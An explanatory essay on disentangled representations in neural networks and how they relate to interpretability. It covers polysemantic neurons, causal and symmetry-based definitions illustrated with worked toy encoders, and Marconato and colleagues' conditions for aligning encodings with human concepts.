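# Disentangled representations and interpretability: can the mixing of concepts inside a network be measured?

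## How networks encode concepts, and why one unit can carry several

A neural network is a series of simple calculations, arranged in layers, that turns an input such as a picture or a sentence into an output such as a label or the next word. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes another list on. The list a layer produces for a given input is that layer's encoding of the input, often called a "representation", and each position in the list is a unit. A unit may be a single artificial neuron or one of the few variables in a deliberately compact model. Training adjusts the calculations to produce the right outputs, but ordinary training doesn't require any one unit to match something a person could name.

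Research on disentangled representations looks for encodings in which, roughly, each unit responds to at most one generative factor. A generative factor is a variable that helped to produce the input. For example, when a program draws a heart on a screen, the heart's size, angle and position are generative factors. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise, such as colour or past tense. Factors and concepts often coincide, but some factors are not concepts, such as sensor noise in a photograph, whose particular values nobody has words for. Some concepts, such as "sporty", are not produced by any single factor.

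A network is easier to interpret when each unit encodes one concept. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, imagine a classifier that tags a picture of a red sports car as "positive". A map of the most influential pixels doesn't show whether the tag depends on the object being a car, being red or being sporty, so nobody can use it to predict the tag for a red bicycle. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a medical example. A radiologist grading knee arthritis with a model's help might want to know whether the grade would change if the x-ray showed no bone spur. With a unit for bone spurs, she can change its value and rerun the rest of the network. But if the unit also carries information about, say, the width of the joint, her edit changes both and the result is misleading.

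### What "carrying" a concept can mean

Correlation is the simplest measure of whether a unit carries a concept. It is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a set of pictures shows small, medium and large balls in equal numbers, coded −1, 0 and 1. A unit that outputs −2, 0 and 2 for them has a correlation of 1 with size. A unit that outputs 1, 0 and 1 also depends on size, but its correlation is 0 because correlation measures only straight-line relations.

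Mutual information picks up the dependence that correlation misses. It is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another:

I(G; M) = H(G) − H(G | M)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Three equally common sizes have an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The unit that outputs 1, 0 and 1 for small, medium and large balls outputs 0 a third of the time. The ball must then be medium, which leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise the ball is equally likely to be small or large, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.67 bits, so the unit carries about 0.92 bits of information about size.

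Neither correlation nor mutual information can separate what a unit responds to from what merely goes along with it. In a collection of fruit photographs where the big fruits are mostly red, a unit that responds only to size will also correlate with colour and share information with it. An intervention can tell the two apart, because it sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the others as they are. Changing a big red apple to green, for example, leaves the size unit's output unchanged. Setting G to g is usually written do(G ← g). Marconato and colleagues build their definitions on interventions because two factors may be correlated through a common cause and still be changeable one at a time.

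### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Many neurons seem to carry several concepts, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) cite a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

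A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network with more features than neurons lets the features overlap. But a shortage of neurons is not the only possible cause. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy network with one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, and each feature determines the next word. If the neuron switches on only for A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for A or B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to both features. That neuron carries 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the feature, while the neuron that responds only to A carries 0.81. The same team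 trained language models in which very few neurons could be active at once, in some cases only one, and the neurons still did not become cleanly interpretable.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can also carry several features for a geometric reason. A network may store its features in perpendicular directions, so that they don't overlap, but if those directions don't line up with the neurons, each neuron carries a little of several features.

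In the autumn of 2026, researchers began to dispute how common polysemantic neurons are in current models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its classic examples, and attributes the messy late layers of Inception v1 to its architecture and to weak tools. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output) have one main role, and that another 7% or so have two related ones. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the cut-off for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), who work with him at the interpretability company Goodfire, followed with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a more technical study of a related model. They found that most neurons have either a single role or one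 that far outweighs the rest, while some are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output, whereas most earlier work studied what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the older finding, since a neuron can fire on both citations and Korean text and still add only one concept each time. One neuron they studied promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which counts as two concepts if judged by the inputs but one if judged by the output.

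The 2026 work makes it doubtful that most neurons in large models are arbitrary mixtures, but it does not supply an agreed count, because the count depends on first deciding what one concept is. Clean neurons would not make a network easy to read, either. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a blog post replying to Goodfire, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to hold its predictions nearly steady. Across the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. The post does not test the 90% estimate.

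### Models that read, impose or extract concepts

The simplest way to look for a concept is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from an encoding. A linear probe multiplies each unit's value by a weight and adds up the results. If it predicts well, the information can be read from the encoding. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that good prediction does not show that the network uses the information. It also does not show that any one unit stands for the concept, because a probe can draw on all of them.

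In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network, g, turns the input x into a short list of named concepts, and another part, f, computes the answer from that list alone, so the output is f(g(x)). People have to label the concepts in the training data. For knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues used ten clinical concepts, and the bottleneck models predicted the arthritis grade about as well as an ordinary network. On bird photographs, their best bottleneck model named the wrong species 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. However, it got individual bird attributes wrong only 3.1% of the time, against 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

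A variational autoencoder, introduced by Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in 2013, learns without labels. Its encoder gives each input a mean and a spread for each of a small number of latent variables, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the input from values drawn from the resulting distributions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows as these distributions move away from a fixed bell curve. Researchers then check whether the latent variables match the generative factors.

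A sparse autoencoder rewrites an existing network's encoding as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input. Bricken and colleagues extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Each feature has a direction in the space of neuron outputs, and the encoding is approximately a constant plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the features' total strength, which pushes most features to zero. The features are meant to be easier to name than the neurons. The need for the longer list is less clear than it was in 2023, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computations as sparse autoencoder features do.

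### Test pictures with known factors, and birds without them

Checking whether units match generative factors requires knowing the factors, so much of the field uses computer-generated images. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 small black-and-white images of a single flat shape. It lists six factors, but the colour is always white, so five vary: 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 angles, and 32 positions in each of two directions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes the factors independent across the set. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) does the same for an object in a simple coloured room. Ten hues each for floor, wall and object, 8 sizes, 4 shapes and 15 viewing angles give 480,000 images. Both sets remain in use; *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025), for instance, tests a new training method on them. Interventions are trivial in both sets,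 since changing only the size means picking the image that differs only in size. The independence that makes this possible is also the sets' weakness, because factors outside a drawing program are rarely so independent.

The bird photographs in Koh and colleagues' experiments come from a dataset called CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 photographs of 200 species and had crowd workers label each one for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as a blue belly or a cone-shaped beak. Nobody knows the generative factors of these photographs, so the attributes are used in their place. Wah, Branson and colleagues warn that such labels are prone to error and subjective judgement. To reduce the noise, Koh and colleagues used 112 attributes and set them by majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows in the data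 had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings. The cleaned label therefore describes the species and can be wrong about the bird in the picture. It also ties the concepts tightly together, because the species now determines all 112.

### Three encoders for one picture

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a much smaller example, where pictures of a ball differ only in colour (G1) and size (G2). The two factors vary independently, and each is distributed symmetrically around a mean of 0 with a variance of 1. A higher G1 makes the ball redder, a lower G1 makes it bluer, and a higher G2 makes it larger. Three encoders each turn a picture into values for two units, M1 and M2.

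Encoder A copies the factors, and encoder B blends them. Encoder C gives each factor its own unit but reverses the middle of the colour scale, so M1 = −G1 when G1 is between −1 and 1, and M1 = G1 outside that range. One ball is somewhat redder and smaller than average, with G1 = 0.5 and G2 = −0.5.

| Encoder | Rule for M1 | Rule for M2 | M1 for this picture | M2 for this picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
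| A | G1 | G2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.8 G1 + 0.6 G2 | 0.6 G1 + 0.8 G2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | −G1 in the middle range, G1 outside it | G2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A person can read both properties directly from encoder A's units. With encoder B, someone who took M1 for colour would conclude that the ball is almost average in colour, because its small size cancels most of its redness in that unit. Encoder B still keeps all the information. The sum (0.8 M1 − 0.6 M2) / 0.28 equals exactly 0.5, the true colour, so a linear probe would score perfectly even though no single unit stands for colour. The mixing is not caused by a shortage of units, since encoder B has two units for two factors.

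Encoder C fails in another way. Its first unit depends only on colour, and each of its values corresponds to exactly one colour. But a person who assumes that higher values mean redder balls will call this ball bluish, and will also misjudge every other ball in the middle of the range except one of exactly average colour.

Is there a score for mixing that rates encoder B worse than encoder A and also works on a real network? Does a low score mean that people can interpret the features? Encoder C, which mixes nothing, is a reason to treat these as separate questions.

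## What it means for an encoding to be disentangled

Researchers talked about disentangling for years before anyone defined it formally. Yoshua Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent described the goal in *Representation Learning* (2012). A photograph results from the interaction of light sources, object shapes and surface materials, and they wanted encodings that separate these factors. The older goal was invariant features, which drop whatever doesn't matter for the task. Because it is often hard to know in advance what will matter, they recommended separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) added that a simple rule, ideally a linear one that uses only a few units, should recover each factor.

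*Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) describes disentanglement in terms of change. When someone flips a light switch during a video, every pixel changes, but an encoding with a unit for "lights on" changes only in that unit. In *β-VAE*, Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) presented a variational autoencoder that multiplies the penalty on its latent variables by a number β greater than 1. They called an encoding disentangled if each unit is sensitive to changes in one generative factor and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. This is close to how most researchers still use the word, but it doesn't specify what kind of change counts or how insensitive a unit has to be.

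### Disentangled variables and disentangled encodings

The word "disentangled" applies both to variables and to encodings. The variables in the process that produces the pictures are disentangled if changing one of them does not change the others. A network's encoding of the pictures is disentangled if each of its units changes with only one of those variables.

Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, illustrate the first property with objects from a 3D printer. If the printer can make certain shapes only in some colours, shape and colour are correlated across the collection. They are still disentangled variables, because repainting an object does not change its shape. The printer is a common cause of both, written C. Marconato and colleagues state the condition as

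p(Gi | C, do(GS ← gS)) = p(Gi | C)

for every factor Gi and every set GS of other factors. In words, for a given state of the common cause, forcing the other factors to any values leaves the distribution of Gi as it was.

### The causal definition

To test an encoding, Suter and colleagues hold one factor fixed, change the others, and check whether a unit moves. They call the size of the movement the post-interventional disagreement, or PIDA. In the slightly more general form that Marconato and colleagues use, it is

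PIDA(Gi, Mj | gi, g−i) = d( p(Mj | do(Gi ← gi)), p(Mj | do(Gi ← gi, G−i ← g−i)) )

Here G−i is all the factors except Gi, and d measures how far apart two distributions are. Suter and colleagues took d to be the distance between the two means. Marconato and colleagues allow other measures, which can also detect changes that leave the mean the same, such as a colour unit becoming noisier when the ball is small.

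EMPIDA takes the worst case over the changed factors and then averages over the values of the fixed one:

EMPIDA(Gi, Mj) = E over gi of [ max over g−i of PIDA(Gi, Mj | gi, g−i) ]

An encoding is disentangled if and only if

max over j of min over i of EMPIDA(Gi, Mj) = 0

For each unit, the minimum selects the factor that, when held fixed, leaves the unit least affected by the other factors. The maximum then selects the unit that is still most affected. A result of zero means that every unit has some factor which, once fixed, prevents anything else from changing that unit.

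In the ball pictures, suppose that colour (G1) and size (G2) each run from −2 to 2, and let d be the distance between means. Encoder B's first unit is M1 = 0.8 G1 + 0.6 G2. With colour fixed at 0.5, the unit averages 0.4, because the sizes average to 0. Setting the size to 2 raises that average to 1.6, a shift of 1.2. No other size shifts it further, and the shift is the same at every colour, so EMPIDA(G1, M1) is 1.2. With size fixed instead, changing the colour shifts the average by up to 0.8 × 2, or 1.6.

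| Encoder and unit | EMPIDA with colour fixed | EMPIDA with size fixed | Smaller value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, M1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, M2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, M1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| B, M2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The largest number in the last column is 0 for encoder A and 1.2 for encoder B, so A is disentangled and B is not. The definition depends only on whether this number is zero. The value 1.2 has no fixed meaning, since doubling a unit's output would double it.

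Encoder C also gets 0, because its colour unit ignores size, even though it reverses the middle of the colour scale. An encoder that outputs the same number for every picture gets 0 too, so the condition rules out mixing but doesn't require the units to carry any information. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which each unit must be a smooth function of a different factor, with a smooth inverse. The constant encoder fails that test, and so does encoder C, because its colour unit jumps at −1 and 1. A colour unit that reverses the whole scale would still pass.

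### The symmetry-based definition

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) starts from transformations of the world instead of a list of factors. Its example is an object on a grid that can move sideways, move up or down, and change colour around a colour wheel. An object that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite edge. Any two of these transformations can be applied in sequence and any of them can be undone, so together they form a group, G. This group splits into three subgroups, one each for horizontal position, vertical position and colour. Each subgroup changes one aspect of the object and leaves the others alone, and transformations from different subgroups give the same result in either order, so G is a direct product, written G = Gx × Gy × Gc.

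Let f(w) be the encoding of a world state w. The definition has three conditions:

1. Every transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on encodings.
2. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the counterpart, so f(g·w) = g·f(w).
3. The space of encodings splits into parts, one for each subgroup, and each subgroup changes only its own part.

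On a grid with N columns, for example, an encoder could store the horizontal position x as a point on a circle, using the cosine and sine of 2πx/N. A step to the right moves that point 1/N of the way around the circle and leaves the rest of the encoding unchanged. If the encoder treats height and colour in the same way, it uses six units for three aspects and is disentangled.

Encoder B can be disentangled under the symmetry-based definition but not under the causal one, which examines single units. Its output equals G1 × (0.8, 0.6) + G2 × (0.6, 0.8), so a redder ball shifts the encoding along the first direction and a larger ball shifts it along the second. Higgins and colleagues don't require the parts to line up with the units, so these two directions can serve as the parts. Encoder B then meets their definition if colour and size wrap around at their ends, as positions do on the grid.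 Their definition guarantees at most one factor per unit only when the parts line up with the units, though Higgins and colleagues write that it keeps this traditional requirement.

Conversely, an encoding of three-dimensional rotations could satisfy the causal definition but not the symmetry-based one. Turning a book by 90° around one axis and then another leaves it in a different orientation than the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations is therefore not a direct product of rotations around three axes, and no encoding can disentangle them in the symmetry-based sense. But a drawing program can set three angles, such as heading, tilt and roll, one at a time. An encoder that could recover each angle in its own unit would satisfy the causal definition with respect to those angles.

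### Properties that are easy to mistake for disentanglement

Statistical independence between units is the likeliest source of confusion, because many training methods encourage it. In the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues warn that standard methods such as principal component analysis can produce independent units that match no factor. Changing one sign in encoder B's rule for M2 gives another encoder, D, which shows how:

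M1 = 0.8 G1 + 0.6 G2

M2 = −0.6 G1 + 0.8 G2

The covariance of the two units is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. If colour and size follow bell curves, the units are independent, yet each still mixes colour with size. Conversely, an encoder that copies the shape and colour of the printed objects is disentangled, but its units are exactly as correlated as the shapes and colours are.

Encoder D also shows that disentanglement is different from having orthogonal (perpendicular) directions. Changing the colour moves its encoding along (0.8, −0.6), and changing the size moves it along (0.6, 0.8). These directions are perpendicular, but both units still mix colour and size. The symmetry-based definition does not even require perpendicular directions, since it counts encoder B, whose two directions are only about 16° apart, as disentangled.

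A sparse encoding has few active units for any given input. *Representation Learning* lists sparsity as one of several assumptions that might help a network disentangle factors, but doesn't equate sparsity with disentanglement. Suppose an encoder divides colours into ten bands and sizes into ten, and gives each of the 100 combinations its own unit. Only one unit is active for each picture, so the encoding is about as sparse as possible, but every unit depends on both colour and size. Encoder A is disentangled but not sparse, since both of its units are active for almost every picture.

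Linear readability is not enough either, because a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly from encoder B, which is not disentangled. The causal definition does not require linear readability, since encoder C satisfies that definition even though no linear rule recovers colour from its reversed scale. Higgins and colleagues describe linear readability as a point of contention in the field and leave it out of their general definition.

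An encoding is disentangled if each unit carries at most one factor, and complete if each factor is stored in a single unit. Suter and colleagues mention storing an angle as its cosine and its sine. This encoding is disentangled because both units depend only on the angle, but it is not complete because the angle is spread over two units. An encoding can also be complete without being disentangled. If ten hues are numbered from 0 to 9 and three sizes from 0 to 2, a single unit can store both as 10 × size + hue, so that 27 means size 2 and hue 7. No information is lost, but the unit carries two factors.

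### Hard cases

When factors are correlated, mutual information can make a unit look mixed even though it is clean by the causal definition. Suppose a printer makes equal numbers of balls and cubes, and that 90% of the balls are red and 90% of the cubes are blue. A unit that copies the colour then carries about 0.53 bits of information about shape, out of a possible 1 bit, yet swapping a red ball for a red cube doesn't change the unit's value. In *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) make the related objection that definitions based on mutual information assume a fixed distribution of factors. Different proportions of colours and shapes would change the 0.53 bits without any change to the encoder. The causal approach also has a practical limit, because if nobody has made a red cube, the collection alone can't show how the unit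 would respond to one.

An encoder may store an object's position in two units, one for its distance from the centre of the screen and one for its angle. An object 3 steps to the right and 4 steps up has a distance of 5 and an angle of about 53°. Moving it straight down by 4 steps changes the distance to 3 and the angle to 0°. Both units are therefore mixed if the factors are horizontal and vertical position, though not if the factors are distance and angle. Under the symmetry-based definition, whether this encoding is disentangled depends on whether position counts as one part or two. When position is a single part, Higgins and colleagues accept any rotation of the axes. Their general definition does not restrict how the numbers inside a part change, so polar coordinates should be acceptable too.

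In *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations*, Muñoz-Gil, Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues (2026) propose using experiments to choose which factors to separate. The encoding should use no more units for each experiment than are needed to predict its outcome. For example, an object's weight depends only on its mass m, and the force on it in an electric field depends only on its charge q. If experimenters can measure each force separately, the encoding (m, q) meets this requirement, but (m, m + q) does not, because predicting the electric force would take both units. If they can measure the electric force only together with the weight, both encodings meet the requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer the one that separates charge from mass. The method therefore provides a principled way to choose the factors, but the choice depends on the available equipment.

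A disentangled encoding can store one category across several units. For example, two on/off units can store four shapes: (0, 0) for a ball, (0, 1) for a cube, (1, 0) for a cone and (1, 1) for a ring. Both units respond only to shape, so the encoding is disentangled by the causal definition, but neither unit identifies the shape by itself. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case with a continuous quantity, in which an encoder stores a voltage V as two numbers, a1 and a2, and V equals the square root of a1² + a2². Neither number alone predicts the voltage.

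Physical laws can tie factors together, as in an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Temperature determines the resistance, and V = IR, so only two of the four can vary freely. At 10 ohms, for example, raising the current from 2 to 3 amperes raises the voltage from 20 to 30 volts. The four quantities are therefore not disentangled variables, and the causal definition of a disentangled encoding does not apply until someone chooses a smaller set.

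Whether a unit counts as mixed depends on which factors are chosen. If the factors are temperature and current, a unit that tracks voltage is mixed, because voltage depends on both. If the factors are temperature and voltage, that unit is clean, and a unit that tracks current is mixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on the task and that nobody can determine it from the encoding alone.

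### Is there one definition or many?

Zhang and Sugiyama write in *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) that the field has no universally agreed formal definition of disentanglement. Newer work keeps adding candidates. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) defines factors by how they act on the observed data, regardless of how often their values occur together. Matthes, Han and Shen propose several criteria and say none is universal. The strictest requires different factors to affect different pixels. The colours of two balls that never overlap would meet it, but the colour and size of a single ball would not, because both affect the pixels at its edge.

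This lack of agreement is a serious objection to claiming, without further detail, that a network "is disentangled". Zhang and Sugiyama offer the best reply in their meta-analysis, where they argue that the definitions share a core. For example, an encoder with two units might encode two factors that are each 0 or 1. They call the encoder modular if its first unit depends only on the first factor and its second unit only on the second. The four combinations (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) must then produce encodings of the form (a, c), (a, d), (b, c) and (b, d). An encoder that outputs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8) loses no information about the factors, because every combination gets a different encoding, but it is not modular.

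The constant encoder is modular, so Zhang and Sugiyama also require explicitness, meaning that the encoding determines all the factors. Modularity is still needed because rotations such as encoder D are explicit too. Zhang and Sugiyama prove that if an encoder has both properties, each factor can be decoded from its own part of the encoding. They also show that the symmetry-based definition has the same structure as modularity, with transformations in place of plain values.

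*Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) reports a consensus on modularity, explicitness and compactness (also called completeness). The consensus on compactness is doubtful, because Higgins and colleagues list it as a point of disagreement, and they, like Suter and colleagues, let several units encode the same factor.

The reply is convincing about the structure of the definitions, but it does not settle the disputed cases. Zhang and Sugiyama assume that the list of factors is given and that the division of the encoding into parts is known. Encoder B is disputed because the two definitions divide the encoding differently. The rotations, the polar coordinates and the circuit are disputed because people can choose different factors. Any statement about mixing therefore has to specify both the factors and the parts.

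Even a correct list of factors may not be useful to people. Whitney imagined videos in which each pixel's hue shifts in proportion to the number of characters in the Arabic name of the object it shows. The most disentangled encoding would match that rule exactly, but he argued that people would find it harder to interpret than a table of English object names and their colour changes.

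## When an encoding matches a person's concepts

As Whitney's example shows, an encoding can match the factors behind the data without matching anything people understand. Marconato and colleagues therefore define interpretability by the person: an encoding is interpretable if a machine and a particular person can use it to communicate. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can use an explanation only if they understand its terms. "Intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor and meaningless to her patient.
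2. When the terms are units of an encoding, a person understands them only if she can give each unit the name of one of her own concepts and the name keeps its meaning.
3. She finds the right name by changing one concept in the input and watching what moves, as if turning a knob and watching a row of dials.
4. This works only if each dial follows a single concept, in a way that she can anticipate.

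They conclude that the units people are meant to read should be aligned with those people's concepts. They call the naming procedure name transfer.

In the ball pictures, a person would have a colour knob, a size knob and two dials, M1 and M2. With encoder A, the colour knob moves only M1, and redder balls give higher readings, so she names that dial "colour". With encoder B, both dials move whichever knob she turns, so she can't name either. With encoder C, the colour knob again moves only M1. But as she turns the knob steadily from −2 to 2, M1 climbs from −2 to −1, jumps to 1, falls to −1, jumps back to 1 and climbs to 2. She can tell that M1 relates to colour, but she can't predict how the next turn of the knob will change the reading.

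### The two conditions

Suppose for now that the person has a concept for each factor she needs, and that she can change each factor without changing the others. Marconato and colleagues require every unit she is meant to read to have the form

Mj = μj(Gπ(j), Nj)

Here π(j) is the factor that unit j follows, Nj is independent random noise, and μj is the rule that turns the factor into the unit's value. The encoding is aligned if it meets two conditions:

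- **D1, no mixing.** Each of the person's factors has at least one unit. As long as Gπ(j) stays fixed, changing the other factors does not change Mj.
- **D2, a monotonic link on average.** As Gπ(j) increases, the average of Mj over the noise always increases or always decreases.

D1 also covers factors that the person has no concept for. A colour unit that changes with noise in the camera's sensor fails D1, even if it does not change with size. D1 allows several units to follow the same factor, because a person can trace each unit back to that factor.

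| Rule for the colour unit | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| G1 (encoder A) | met | met |
| −2 G1 | met | met |
| G1³ | met | met |
| 0.8 G1 + 0.6 G2 (encoder B) | not met | no single factor to test |
| Middle of the scale reversed (encoder C) | met | not met |
| The same number for every picture | met | not met |

Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to the causal definition of disentanglement, since both require each unit to have some factor which, once fixed, shields it from changes to the others. (The equivalence needs a small qualification. Two units that both copy colour are disentangled, but they leave size without a unit, which D1 forbids.)

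Alignment requires both disentanglement (D1) and D2, so disentanglement alone is not enough. For example, Encoder C mixes no concepts, but a person would still misread it.

Alignment also makes it easier to name what each part of an encoding represents. Suppose a person has ten yes-or-no concepts, and a network stores the same information in a scrambled but reversible code. To work out the code, she needs, in the worst case, a labelled example of each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the encoding is aligned, she needs only one change per concept, or ten in all.

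### Groups of concepts, and concepts that affect each other

D1 and D2 exclude some encodings that people read easily when the definitions are applied to single units. For example, distance and angle describe an object's position well, but each depends on both the x and y coordinates. Categories such as shape have no order, so "monotonic" has no meaning for them.

Marconato and colleagues therefore add a block-wise version, which sorts both the factors and the units into blocks. Each block of units may depend on only one block of factors, but mixing within a block is allowed. The rule that links two blocks does not have to be monotonic, but it must be invertible on average and "simulatable", meaning that a person can follow it in their head.

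For example, an encoder might turn the axes by 90° and double the scale, so that an object 3 steps to the right and 4 steps up gets the values (−8, 6). Most people could follow that. Hardly anyone could follow an encoder that stores (x² − y², 2xy), which gives (−7, 24) for the same object, although this rule is also invertible if both coordinates are positive.

The formal conditions don't limit which concepts may share a block. Marconato and colleagues say that the concepts should be semantically compatible, and that putting nose shape and sky colour together would make naming much harder, but they offer no test of compatibility. If colour and size form one block, encoder B passes every formal condition, because its blend can be undone exactly. Whether B counts as aligned then depends on whether a person can undo the blend in her head. In the preprint of their paper, they suggest assessing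 this with user studies. So the block-wise definition is more realistic, but it loses the main advantage of D1 and D2, which is that they can be applied without asking people.

The other complication is that concepts can affect each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, but painting it does not change its temperature. Suppose an encoding has one unit for the temperature in Celsius, another for the temperature in Fahrenheit, and a third for colour. Heating the metal changes all three units, as a person who knows about hot metal would expect. This is not mixing, because the colour unit changes only when the colour does. If she holds the colour fixed while heating the metal, the colour unit does not change. Block-wise alignment therefore still makes sense when one concept affects another.

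Alignment doesn't guarantee that edits inside the network will behave as expected. If someone raises the temperature units directly and the network has no internal link from temperature to colour, the colour unit will still show cold metal. Marconato and colleagues describe this case and conclude that, for edits to be reliable, changing a unit must also have the same effects inside the network as changing the corresponding concept has in the person's own causal picture. The radiologist who edits the bone-spur unit needs this match because she assumes that the rest of the network will respond as a knee would.

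### Whose concepts, and where the knobs come from

Alignment is relative to a particular person's concepts. Most concept labels come from existing collections, so a network trained on them learns the labellers' concepts, which may differ from those of the person reading the explanation even when the names are the same. Marconato and colleagues consider several remedies. Crowd workers are cheap but can't label medical images reliably. Language models can supply labels, but they may leave out a necessary concept or blend several meanings of a word. Their most practical suggestion is to train on general labels first and then adjust the network with a small number of labels from the actual user, perhaps only for the least aligned concepts. But choosing those concepts requires estimating alignment without full labels, a problem they leave open.

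The factors that generate the data may also not match anyone's concepts. An apple looks ripe because of biological processes that most people couldn't name. They see that it is red, but redness is not one of the causes, so an encoding aligned with the biology would be useless to most shoppers. The definition's formula works equally well with a person's concepts in place of the generative factors, but the conditions are then harder to test. A drawing program can change any factor by itself, whereas nobody can make a real apple redder and leave everything else about it the same. People's concepts, such as "red" and "ripe", also often depend on each other, and Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that no existing score suits concepts of that kind.

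The third premise has a related weakness. Real photographs have no knobs to turn, so people usually name units by showing the network labelled pictures and looking for units that match the labels. Marconato and colleagues say this is "in a sense" like turning knobs. The comparison fails when concepts are correlated, as size and colour were in the fruit photographs. Someone could then easily name a size unit "red", a mistake that turning a knob would have exposed.

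### Is "monotonic" the right meaning of "simple"?

Marconato and colleagues defend D2 as a cautious choice. Copying, rescaling and reversing a scale all preserve meaning, and monotonic rules include these cases along with many curved ones. They add that some applications may need a stricter rule.

A stricter rule will often be necessary, because D2 allows some units that are hard to interpret. The unit G1³ meets D2, but a change in colour from 0.1 to 0.3 changes its value by only 0.026, while an equal change from 1.8 to 2 changes it by about 2.2. A person would probably conclude that the unit does not respond to most of the colour scale.

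D2 also concerns only averages, so it sets no limit on noise. A unit that equals G1 plus normally distributed noise with a variance of 1 meets both conditions. Yet if two balls have colours 0.5 and 0, the unit gives the less red ball the higher reading about 36% of the time.

For a yes-or-no concept, D2 requires only that the unit's average differ between "yes" and "no". All the attributes in the bird photographs are of this type, so D1 is nearly the only constraint there. But D2 is too strict for hue, which runs in a circle from red back to red. No single unit can follow the whole circle in order without a jump, so hue has to be treated as a block.

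Marconato and colleagues also propose a way to check D2 separately from D1. For pairs of inputs that differ in one factor, it computes the rank correlation between their distance in that factor and their distance in the encoding. For the four colours −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, encoder A scores 1 and encoder C about 0.17, so the check detects the reversed scale. But G1³ scores only about 0.95, although it meets D2 perfectly, because the check measures whether distances keep their order. That is stricter than monotonicity and arguably closer to what a reader needs.

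### Is alignment enough, and is it necessary?

Marconato and colleagues do not claim that alignment guarantees understanding, and they leave the design of good displays to others. A person can misread a well-aligned explanation because she is distracted or because it contains too much information. A more serious gap is that alignment does not ensure faithfulness. When a separate method extracts features from a network to explain it, those features can match a person's concepts perfectly and still misrepresent how the network reached its answer, because alignment concerns only the link between the features and the person.

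They also don't think alignment has to be perfect. People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what words mean, so approximate alignment may be enough, and how approximate it can be depends on the application. Alignment can also be limited to the values that come up. If a network's explanations of ripeness involve only red, it doesn't matter how the network encodes blue. Under this weaker requirement, even encoder C can be aligned. If every ball has a colour between −1 and 1, the encoder's colour unit simply reverses the scale, so the encoder is aligned. It is also aligned if every colour lies outside that range, so it misleads only people who see both kinds of ball.

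A network's own units don't have to be aligned either, if something else translates them. With encoder B, for example, a person could read the output of a linear probe instead of the dials. The translated features then have to be aligned, and we again have to ask whether they are faithful to the network.

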